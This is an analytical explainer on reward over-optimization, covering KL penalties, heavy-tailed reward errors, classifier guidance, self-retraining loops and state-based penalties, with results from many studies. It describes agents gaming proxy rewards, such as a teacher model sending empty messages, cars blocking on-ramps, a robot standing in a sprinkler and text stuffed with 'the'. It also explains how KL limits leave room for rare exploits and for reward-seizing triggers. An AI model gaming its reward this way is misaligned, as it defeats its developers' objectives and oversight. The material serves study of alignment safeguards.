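If true value is normally distributed under the reference policy, a divergence of K nats can shift its average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is about 0.02 at 0.0003 nats. The proxy score can therefore rise arbitrarily high while true value stays near its average under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

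The result depends on these assumptions:

- The proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average.
- True value is light-tailed.
- Each action has a predictable effect, and the score depends only on the final state. A chatbot meets this condition, because each token simply extends the text and the reward model scores the finished response. An agent whose actions have uncertain effects doesn't.

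The proof does not require error and true value to be independent. But it shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β would more likely increase both reward and divergence, and perhaps true value too. They expect true value to end up near the reference policy's level if developers cap the divergence instead.

### What light tails guarantee

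The good case requires independence as well as light tails. The tilt multiplies each output's probability by exp(s × [value + error]), which equals exp(s × value) × exp(s × error). If value and error are independent, each factor shifts only its own quantity. True value then rises as much as it would if the developer had optimized it directly at the same pressure, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. For example, if both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a pressure of 2 raises true value by two points and the proxy by four, with a KL divergence of 4 nats.

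Kwa and colleagues prove that average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if value and error are light-tailed and independent, true value has no upper limit, and the proxy score varies continuously. An optimum must also exist at every β, which light tails alone don't ensure. For example, an error that exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ is light-tailed, but Z becomes infinite once the pressure reaches 1. In the bell-curve example, true value could then gain at most one point.

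They prove a similar pair of results for a system that keeps only outputs above a score threshold, as an exact quantilizer does. Both assume that error and true value are independent, and both need slightly stricter conditions on the tails. With light-tailed error, average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. With heavy-tailed error and a sufficiently lighter tail for true value, average true value falls back to the prior's average. So a quantilizer's limit on harm does not guarantee that strict selection will raise average true value above the prior's.

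Independence is the doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They give an example in which true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet almost every very high score comes from a large error on a middling output, so selecting for higher scores doesn't keep raising true value. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1, because the best of the middling outputs need the least help from error.)

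Dependence is also their main explanation for why true value fell in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, even though reward models seem to have light tails. The three-output example shows the same thing, since its scores never exceed 15. Heavy tails can make a KL penalty fail, but their absence doesn't show that the penalty will work.

### Tails of two real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

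Pythia's scores looked roughly like bell curves, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a developer would use a chatbot rather than a random-token generator as the reference policy.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token strings with very high Starling scores. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13.4 nats and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The construction in the proof doesn't work with an exploit that has such a low score and is so improbable under Llama.

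This evidence leaves several possibilities open. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the search examined a tiny fraction of them. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. Kwa and colleagues also expect heavy tails to be more likely in future rewards tied to real-world outcomes, such as financial returns. (Strictly speaking, a reward model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. The theorems matter in practice if that score is enormous.)

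To see the failure happen, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a proxy score with an artificial error. The proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus, based on how often a response used the word "the", to the score from an ordinary reward model, which stood in for true value. Training adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote readable text that used "the" rather often. Later its responses were full of the word, and the proxy score passed one billion.

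### Replies and further tests

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also studies a proxy equal to the goal plus independent error. It finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. When goal and error jointly follow bell curves, they show that outputs selected for a proxy score above a high threshold m have an average goal value of about

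m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a and b are the variances of the goal and the error, and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point of proxy brings 0.8 points of the goal. They restrict this result to cases where a is larger than b. The formula also gives a harmful case outside that range. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each point of proxy costs a quarter of a point. But a + c is also the covariance between proxy and goal on ordinary outputs, so a developer would notice a negative correlation in an ordinary accuracy test. The dangerous cases are those in which the relationship changes in the tail.

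Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the goal averages 1 and large errors occur mostly on outputs where the goal is close to zero. In one version, the probability of an error above x is 1/x², and outputs that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001. With the lighter tail 1/x³, that average is 0.000001. The goal value ends up far below the prior's level in this example, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. A developer therefore has to know which outputs the score overrates, as well as by how much.

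Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested heavy tails in actual training. They raised a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, which makes the tail heavier without changing which response ranks higher. Under a KL penalty, the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. They also tried penalties based on *Rényi divergence*, a family that includes KL at order 1. At order 2, Rényi divergence is the logarithm of C, the average probability ratio that chi-squared penalties limit. With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's rating typically rose and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's own weaknesses.

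They used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one. The transformation would not affect best-of-n or quantilizers, which use only the ranking of outputs by score. Zhang and colleagues agree with Kwa and colleagues that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

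### The ceiling on a classifier's score

Classifier guidance has no heavy upper tail, because its proxy score is the log of the classifier's confidence and can't exceed ln 1 = 0. This limit keeps an exploit's advantage small, as the earlier comparison of a corgi picture with a fooling image showed. An exploit can outscore a picture with a confidence of 0.9 by at most 0.105 points, or 0.105 × s nats after the tilt.

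The protection depends on how well good pictures already score. The table gives the pressure at which an exploit with full confidence overtakes them.

| Confidence in good pictures | Exploit a million times rarer | Exploit a trillion times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,375 | 2,749 |
| 0.9 | 131 | 262 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 6 |

Published sweeps of classifier guidance stop at a scale of about 10. At that scale, the upper limit on the classifier's score rules out a rare exploit if the classifier readily recognizes good pictures, but not if it gives them a confidence of only 1%, because an exploit could then score far higher than they do.

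The raw class score, which a network computes before converting it to a probability, has no such ceiling. Suppose a good picture has a raw score of 10 for "corgi" and the other classes together amount to 7.8, which gives a confidence of 0.9. A strange picture might have a raw score of 40 for "corgi" and 30 for the other classes together. Its raw score for "corgi" is 30 points higher than the good picture's, but its log-probability for "corgi" is only 0.105 higher. At a pressure of 1, guidance by the raw score would favour the strange picture even if it were a trillion times rarer. Reward models normally output a raw score of this kind.

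### The implied classifier in classifier-free guidance

In classifier-free guidance, the classifier exists only as a ratio of two learned models. By Bayes' rule,

p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)/p(x)

With exact probabilities, the implied confidence still can't exceed 1, because the pictures with label y are among all pictures and so p(x) is at least p(y) × p(x|y). But for a text prompt, even a good picture's confidence may be far below 1. A picture that fits the prompt perfectly could have had thousands of other captions, so the exact confidence in this one might be 0.1%. An exploit with full confidence would then have an advantage of 6.9 × s nats, where s is the guidance scale. At a scale of 5, that is enough to make up for the exploit being 10¹⁵ times rarer.

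With learned models, nothing keeps the score below the ceiling. Suppose a picture is a single number, x, and the network's distributions are normal and centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for labelled pictures and 0.9 for all pictures together. These are inconsistent, because the full set includes the labelled pictures and so can't have thinner tails. The logarithm of the ratio of the labelled density to the overall density is then 0.117 × x² plus a constant, which grows without limit. Above a guidance scale of about 5.3, the tilted distribution doesn't exist, because its density would keep rising as x moves away from zero.

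Pixel values have a limited range, so a real sampler can't increase them indefinitely. Ho and Salimans found that pictures were still recognizable at a guidance scale of 4, so gross errors of this kind are probably uncommon at moderate settings. A bound on the score can't explain that result, because their method doesn't guarantee one. The limited range of pixel values and the strength of the prior are more likely reasons.

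### Giving a reward model a ceiling

A developer can add the missing ceiling. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the raw reward with the log-probability that a response would beat a fixed reference answer:

new reward = ln σ(reward − reference reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Like a classifier's log-probability, the transformed reward can't exceed zero. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At a pressure of 1, the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, while the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. In the paper's experiments, the transformed reward gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence, as judged by other models.

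*Clipping* is simpler. It replaces every score above a limit with the limit. In the three-output example, a limit of 6 would cut the exploit's advantage from ten points to one and raise the crossover pressure from 2.5 to 25. With a limit of 5, the exploit would never overtake the good outputs.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that the details matter. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with several versions of the same reward. Another language model compared the results with the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

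| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| σ(reward − reference reward), without the logarithm | 70.8% |

Fixed ceilings also reduced over-optimization in a separate comparison. The clipping in the table may have failed because its limits depend on the running average, which rises as the policy exploits the score. The log-sigmoid has a ceiling but no floor, so very low scores might still have disrupted training. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounded rewards to steadier training of the critic, the network that predicts future reward. The benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic, so these results are only partly evidence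 about exploits.

A ceiling on the score also helps only if β is large enough. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty's cap of e^(R/β) is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, but e¹⁰⁰ when β is 0.01, which is too large to offer any protection.

When large values are real, clipping can replace one error in the score with another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account because its reward is clipped. Clipping also doesn't prevent exploits that are common under the prior, or correct a score that rates every available good output poorly.

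### What samples can show about the tail

To estimate a tail, a developer can score many outputs from the reference policy and compare the highest scores with those expected from a bell curve. The developer can also use the *Hill estimator*, which divides each score above a cutoff by the cutoff and averages the logarithms of the results. For a power law, this average settles at a stable value as the cutoff rises, which is one third for the 1/x³ tail. Kwa and colleagues found no such stable value for Starling's scores on the Llama texts.

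These methods describe only the part of the tail that the sample reaches. If none of 16,000 outputs has a huge score, the developer can be 95% confident that such outputs make up less than about one in 5,300. Training can exploit outputs much rarer than that. Suppose the reward model overrates one output in a million by 1,000 points. A sample of 16,000 has a 98% chance of missing it. Yet a policy can produce that output 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, which raises its average score by 10 points. A larger sample or a search for high-scoring strings covers more of the tail but always leaves some outputs unchecked.

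The scores also can't show how much of a high score is error, so people have to rate the highest-scoring outputs themselves. If they find that quality stops improving above some score, the developer can clip the score there. The clip limits even exploits that didn't appear in the sample, provided that people can recognize bad outputs.

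## Asking for outcomes the prior has rarely seen

A limit that keeps rare exploits unlikely also keeps equally rare good outcomes unlikely. This hardly matters for generating faces, but records of human behaviour contain few plans as good as those people would want from a very capable AI. Researchers could study this problem with pictures by testing Gao's prediction about withheld faces.

### A generator that has never seen a face

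Gao predicted that using a classifier to get good faces from a diffusion model trained without any would be "really fiddly or impossible".

The tilted distribution shows why he might be right. A trained network rarely gives any picture a probability of exactly zero, so the outcome depends on how improbable a face is. When one picture in 100 shows a face, a generator that always produces faces has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the prior. If withholding faces from training cuts that probability to one in a trillion, the divergence is 27.6 nats. A pattern in tree bark that fools the classifier may then be far more common under the prior than a real face.

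The closest thing to a test appears in *GLIDE* (2021), which describes an early text-to-image diffusion model. To make misuse harder, the developers trained a small version on internet images filtered to remove people and human-like objects. This model never produced a recognizable human, even when they tried many prompts designed to defeat the filter. They then guided it with CLIP, a separate model trained on unfiltered images that scores how well an image matches a caption. The guided model produced some recognizable facial expressions and, for the prompt "a happy person", objects that looked like faces.

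That resembles what Gao predicted, but the missing faces may not be the cause. CLIP was a weak guide even for ordinary requests. In a test with the full-sized GLIDE, people rated CLIP-guided pictures as hardly more realistic than unguided ones and much less realistic than those from classifier-free guidance. Nobody had removed recycling symbols, but the filtered model drew those badly too, probably because it had less data to learn from. When the developers paired CLIP with a public model trained on ImageNet, the pictures were often more recognizable but of roughly the same quality. The filter also left in animals, so the training data still contained some faces.

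*GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024) withheld far more, training a diffusion model only on goldfish and tiger sharks. A classifier covering all the ImageNet classes then guided each picture equally toward one of the two fish and toward a class missing from the diffusion model's training data. Every result was still a goldfish or a shark, but with some feature of the unseen class, such as the oblong shape of a baguette or a snowy background. Because half of the guidance was toward a fish, the experiment can't show what guidance toward the unseen class alone would have produced.

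Neither experiment settles Gao's prediction. A decisive test would compare two models of the same size, one trained with faces removed from its data and the other with an equal number of random pictures removed. The same classifier would guide both models over a range of guidance scales, and people would rate the generated faces.

New combinations are a milder form of novelty, and image generators handle some of them well. The GLIDE models trained on the full dataset could draw a hedgehog using a calculator, but the full-sized model failed to draw a cat with eight legs or a car with triangular wheels. The hedgehog and the calculator keep their usual forms, while the other two requests contradict how cats and wheels look in almost all training pictures of them. If plans work the same way, a prior over behaviour would allow new arrangements of familiar steps more readily than steps that contradict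 normal practice.

### How far past the data a reward can reach

*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a user asks for more reward than the data usually contain. In the paper's method, a reward model learns from a small set of examples with noisy scores and then scores a much larger set. A diffusion model learns to generate examples that match a given score. The user then asks for a target score, *a*.

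They assume that each example consists of D numbers but varies in only d independent ways, so realistic examples fill a small part of the space. They then bound the shortfall, which is the target minus the average true reward, by the sum of three errors:

- The reward model may be wrong about outputs unlike the examples it learned from.
- The diffusion model may misrepresent what realistic examples with that score look like.
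- Some outputs may leave the realistic region, where true reward can drop sharply.

In the simplest case, the bound on the second error is proportional to a × max(a, d). If d is 16, raising the target a from 4 to 8 doubles the bound, while raising it from 32 to 64 quadruples it. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many unscored examples. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) derives a similar bound for classifier-free guidance, and that bound also depends on how far the requested outputs lie from the data.

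These are upper limits, so real losses could be smaller, but a simulation with d = 16 showed the same pattern. The average true reward rose almost in step with the target at first, then fell as the target kept increasing. Yuan and colleagues also guided Stable Diffusion with a learned copy of a reward that favoured colourful scenes. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between it and the true reward.

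So guidance can go somewhat beyond the data, but quality falls faster the further it goes. This claim is weaker than Gao's, but it supports his view that quality falls as requests become less typical.

### Why an imitator can't rule out strange actions

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly the opposite worry, that the prior rules out too little in new situations. The paper studies an agent whose KL divergence from a Bayesian imitator is limited. The imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves, giving more weight to hypotheses that fit the record of that person's behavior.

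An agent can diverge little from the imitator and still diverge greatly from the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitator's data don't rule it out, so the imitator gives pressing it a 1% chance. The person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

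Their main theorem shows how much room this uncertainty leaves:

1. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the person's actions. A program b bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵇ, so simpler programs count for more.
2. Take any of these programs and add an instruction to pursue nearly the highest possible reward once some event happens for the first time. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the new program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
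3. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Every hypothesis has a modified version like this. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives reward-seeking programs at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight.
5. An agent that starts seeking reward at that point can't be more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to produce any sequence of actions. Its KL divergence is at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

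(The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit than the proof supports.)

If the instruction were 20 bits long, the imitator would give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million. The KL divergence from following it would be at most 13.9 nats, however long the agent acted. By the earlier calculation for an exploit of that rarity, an agent limited to 10 nats could still follow it 76% of the time. The 20-bit figure is invented, and a real instruction would probably be longer because it has to describe the event, the reward and how close to the maximum the agent should get.

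A developer who wants to keep the agent from near-maximal reward must set the KL budget for its whole lifetime below roughly this amount. More training data hardly raises the safe budget, because it rules out familiar events as triggers but always leaves some simple event that hasn't happened yet. For example, "step number 10¹⁰⁰" takes only a few symbols to write, and no agent has reached it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can imitate people until such an event happens and use its KL budget afterwards.

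The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run exactly, and it doesn't prove that near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues base that claim on other work, including *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, and on the possibility that a capable agent would seize control of its own reward. They don't think KL is an especially poor choice of limit. They show that an agent limited by total variation distance, another common measure of difference, would move probability only toward reward-maximizing actions, even if its reference policy were a perfect copy of the trusted person.

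### The teacher who said nothing

To test whether a real language model leaves similar room, Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model not trained with reinforcement learning, wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's reference policy. A second model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward.

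They first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They then built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 points. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty turns. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more empty turns, so further empty messages added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it sent empty messages less reliably.

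Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total KL budget halved the average divergence per token. The agent was silent about as often as before with 10 nats, and more often with 20. A low KL per token can therefore hide a complete change in behaviour. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

A KL limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference policy does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. But Mixtral learned from written text, which may include damaged transcripts with blank turns, so the comparison is a guess. The conversation was also fairly ordinary, so the experiment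 didn't test the claim about unprecedented events. It does support the claim that simple, unhuman behaviour can require little KL divergence from the reference policy.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 60%. The cautious policy takes the first action 40% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks a person for help the other 30% of the time.

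If the set includes the true description of the person, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the person's. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the person, so the agent can't take any action the person would never take.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this remedy. The remedy also makes Gao's complaint more serious, because it removes the leftover probability that an agent could use to do something new. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such limit might hold back superhuman intelligence, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

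### The price of a new plan

A limit on KL divergence from the prior can allow bad plans and exclude good ones, because a plan's divergence depends on how predictable it is, not how good it is. Consider an excellent plan with 30 unusual steps, each with a 10% probability given the steps before it. Always following that plan requires 69 nats of KL divergence, while the teacher's silence required less than 20. A limit low enough to exclude simple bad behaviour like the silence would therefore exclude this plan too.

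With the ideal imitator as the prior, the brilliant plan would also incur only a small KL penalty. One of the imitator's short programs searches for the best plan, so the penalty would apply to choosing that search rather than to each step of the plan. But if the reward were wrong, the same program would find the best exploit. A real network can't take this shortcut unless it can already plan that well.

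If the restraint applies to plans rather than outcomes, as Gao expected, his objection is weaker for tasks that can be done in ordinary steps. A laboratory that screens 10,000 compounds by routine methods may find a drug that nobody imagined. The objection is strongest for goals that need steps people have never taken.

Cannell didn't see why imperfect planning should lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones. It might not if the agent didn't select among plans, but an agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted value tends to pick one it has overrated, as the maze planners did.

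### Retraining on the model's own outputs

Cannell's main reply was that a planner would learn to do new things if developers retrained it on its own plans. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives theoretical support for this. It shows that when the diffusion model stays fixed, guidance settles on a compromise between the objective and the original data. One objective in the paper's simulations has the form 10 − (x − 3)², which peaks at x = 3. If the data are centred on zero, the weakest restraint the theorem covers leaves the average output at x = 1.5, halfway to the peak.

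When the model was also retrained on its own guided samples, it reached the objective's maximum, and the samples moved outside the region of the original data. In the simulations, they also strayed further from the structure the model had originally learned. Reaching the maximum did no harm because the objective was assumed to be exactly right, but with a proxy score, the same procedure would maximize the proxy.

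A short calculation shows what happens to the original protection. Suppose each round multiplies the current distribution by exp(s × r(x)) and renormalizes, then uses the result as the next prior. After k rounds, the distribution is

π_k(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(k × s × r(x))

The pressures add, so k rounds with a penalty of β each have the same target as one round with a penalty of β/k. The table shows this for the three-output example, with a cautious pressure of 0.5 in each round.

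| Rounds | Good outputs | Exploit | Mean true value | KL from previous round (nats) | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | under 0.0000001% | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.00001% | 3.0 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.003% | 4.7 | 0.33 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 99.1% | 0.45% | 4.9 | 0.06 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 59.7% | 40.2% | −1.0 | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 1.0% | 99.0% | −9.9 | 0.85 | 29.7 |

No round moves the policy more than 1.5 nats, and the six moves add up to only 3.6 nats, but the final policy is 29.7 nats from the original. The fourth round changes the policy least, so a developer who watched only the change per round would think training had settled just before it collapsed. The same arithmetic applies when developers reset the reference policy during language-model training. A real run might never sample an isolated exploit, but each round increases the chance that it will.

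Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that something similar can happen without deliberate reinforcement learning. Services such as Midjourney show users several pictures, and the ones users pick can end up in later training data. If users choose among very many pictures, t rounds of retraining on their picks match a single KL-penalized run with β equal to 1/t. As long as users choose among at least two pictures, the reward approaches the highest level the original model could produce over repeated rounds, and its variation disappears. If users choose among four pictures, each round can make a picture at most four times as likely, but ten rounds can make it about a million times as likely.

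Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing original data back in at every round keeps a KL divergence bounded. The amount of original data matters a lot. Suppose users choose among four pictures and always pick an exploit when they see one.

- If chosen pictures make up 20% of the training data, no picture ever becomes more than four times as likely as it was originally.
- If they make up 50%, a rare exploit roughly doubles in frequency each round. Starting at one in a trillion, it passes 1% of outputs after about 33 rounds and levels off near 46%.

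In the second case, the original distribution's divergence from the new one is still at most 0.69 nats. Mixing in old data guarantees that ordinary pictures remain common but not that exploits remain rare.

Measuring the KL penalty from the original policy in every round would preserve the protection. But the optimal policy would then be the same each time, so retraining would not extend what the agent can achieve. Without a fixed reference, the safety of Cannell's proposal depends on developers' checks between rounds.

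People could inspect the outputs before each retraining and remove the exploits they recognize. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of the exploit against a good output by e⁵, or 148. To keep those odds from rising, people would have to remove more than 99.3% of the exploits every time.

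## From one picture to a long series of actions

Divergence builds up within a single task as well as over rounds of retraining. An image generator's task ends with one picture, while an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens, run commands in between, and make lasting changes to its environment.

### How a small penalty per step adds up

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The KL divergence of a whole sequence is therefore the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories that the new policy produces:

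KL(sequence) = E[KL(step 1) + KL(step 2) + … + KL(step T)]

By the *chain rule*, a policy's total divergence from its reference is the sum of its expected divergences at each token. A policy that diverges by 0.01 nats per token is hard to tell from its reference. Where the reference chooses between two equally likely words, the policy might choose one of them 57% of the time. But over 10,000 tokens, the divergence adds up to 100 nats. To keep the total to 10 nats, a developer can allow only 0.001 nats per token, which shifts the same choice from 50% to 52%.

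To see what each limit allows, suppose the quality of a step follows a bell curve under the reference policy and the agent divides its divergence evenly among the steps. By the earlier formula, k nats per step then raise the average quality of a step by √(2k) standard deviations. The last column shows how many steps with a reference probability of one in a million the agent could take in every task if it used all its allowed divergence on them, at 13.8 nats each.

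| Task and limit | Total nats | Average gain per step (standard deviations) | One-in-a-million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, 10 nats | 10 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 tokens, 10 nats in total | 10 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 10,000 tokens, 0.01 nats per token | 100 | 0.14 | 7 |

The looser limit gives weak protection because seven such steps in a row are more than enough for most exploits. The tighter limit allows hardly any improvement but still lets the agent take a single one-in-a-million step in 76% of tasks. General improvement needs some divergence at every step, while an exploit may need it at only a few, as with Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher.

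The choice is less stark if the reference policy already contains a consistent pattern of good work. Suppose one in 1,000 of its transcripts shows an expert at work from start to finish. An agent that always works like that expert has a divergence of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the task, because after a few expert steps the reference policy also predicts more of them. A model trained on a lot of human text probably contains many consistent patterns of behavior, including undesirable ones.

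With a fixed penalty coefficient β instead of a budget, the limit on total divergence depends on how often the agent receives reward. An agent incurs no penalty by following the reference policy, so at the optimum its total penalty never exceeds the reward it gains by deviating. If it receives one score between 0 and R at the end of the task, its total divergence is at most R/β, or 100 nats when R is 1 and β is 0.01, regardless of the task's length. If it receives such a score at each of T steps, the limit is T times as large.

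Frequent reward also helps exploits that keep earning reward. Suppose an agent can enter an exploit with one step that has a reference probability of one in a million. After that step, the reference would continue the exploit, and each step earns 0.01 points more than honest work. If the exploit lasted one step, it would beat honest work only at a pressure above about 1,400. Over 10,000 steps, the advantage grows to 100 points while the penalty stays at 13.8 nats, so a pressure of 0.14 is enough.

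The analogy with pictures is weaker for long tasks but still holds, because a developer usually knows roughly how long a task will be and can work out the total. But a β that was safe for single replies may be far too small for a long task.

### Ordinary actions with lasting effects

Unlike a picture, an action has direct effects, and a KL penalty doesn't measure them. Programmers delete folders every day, so a reference policy trained on their work will give the delete command a fair probability during a clean-up. An agent that deletes a folder may therefore show almost no divergence from the reference at that step, even if the folder held the only copy of a company's records and the deletion can't be undone.

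Small changes that matter little alone can also add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. An agent sets the patient's insulin doses, and its proxy score puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The agent can stay close to the reference policy by giving only slightly less insulin each time, but the shortfall accumulates, and typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

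They prove that penalizing differences between actions can't in general guarantee an improvement in true value. The proof uses an agent that usually starts in a good state and at each step may move to a bad state, from which it can't return. The proxy rates these two states the wrong way round, but it agrees with true value elsewhere, so it still correlates with true value overall.

Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of leaving the good state at each step, and the new policy has a 2% chance. The divergence is about 0.004 nats for each step in the good state. The good state's share of the time spent in the two states, with later steps counting for less, falls from a half to a third. If both probabilities are ten times smaller and the task is ten times longer, the divergence per step falls to 0.0004 nats, but the share still falls from a half to a third. For any penalty on the average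 difference per step, Laidlaw and colleagues can make the task long enough that the penalty fails to prevent the same harm.

This works because they choose the task after fixing the penalty. If the developer knows the task's length, the chain rule gives some protection, because the KL divergence between the states that two policies visit is at most the average divergence per step multiplied by the effective number of steps. The developer could raise the penalty in proportion to the length, but that would again produce the tiny allowances in the table above.

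### Penalizing unusual states instead of unusual actions

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing differences between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, again with later steps counting for less. Their penalty is based on the chi-squared divergence between the two measures. Here that divergence is C − 1, where C is the average probability ratio from the earlier discussion of chi-squared penalties.

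This penalty does come with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true value over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then, for any policy that stays within the states and actions the reference sometimes visits,

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × (C − 1))]

With a correlation of 0.8 and a C of 5, the subtracted term is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations, true value has risen by at least 0.375, but a proxy rise of only 1 doesn't guarantee any improvement. A developer could check this during training if their estimate of the correlation is right. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy gets a positive guarantee.

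Occupancy measures can't be calculated exactly in large environments, so the method trains a discriminator to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates how much more often the new policy visits each state-action pair than the reference policy does, and the method lowers the training reward accordingly. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

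Besides the insulin simulator, they tested the method on three control tasks with flawed proxies:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, while the true goal was short journeys for everyone. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely.
- In a simulated pandemic, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
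- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes. The proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

The table gives median true reward over five training runs. Higher, or less negative, is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
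| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
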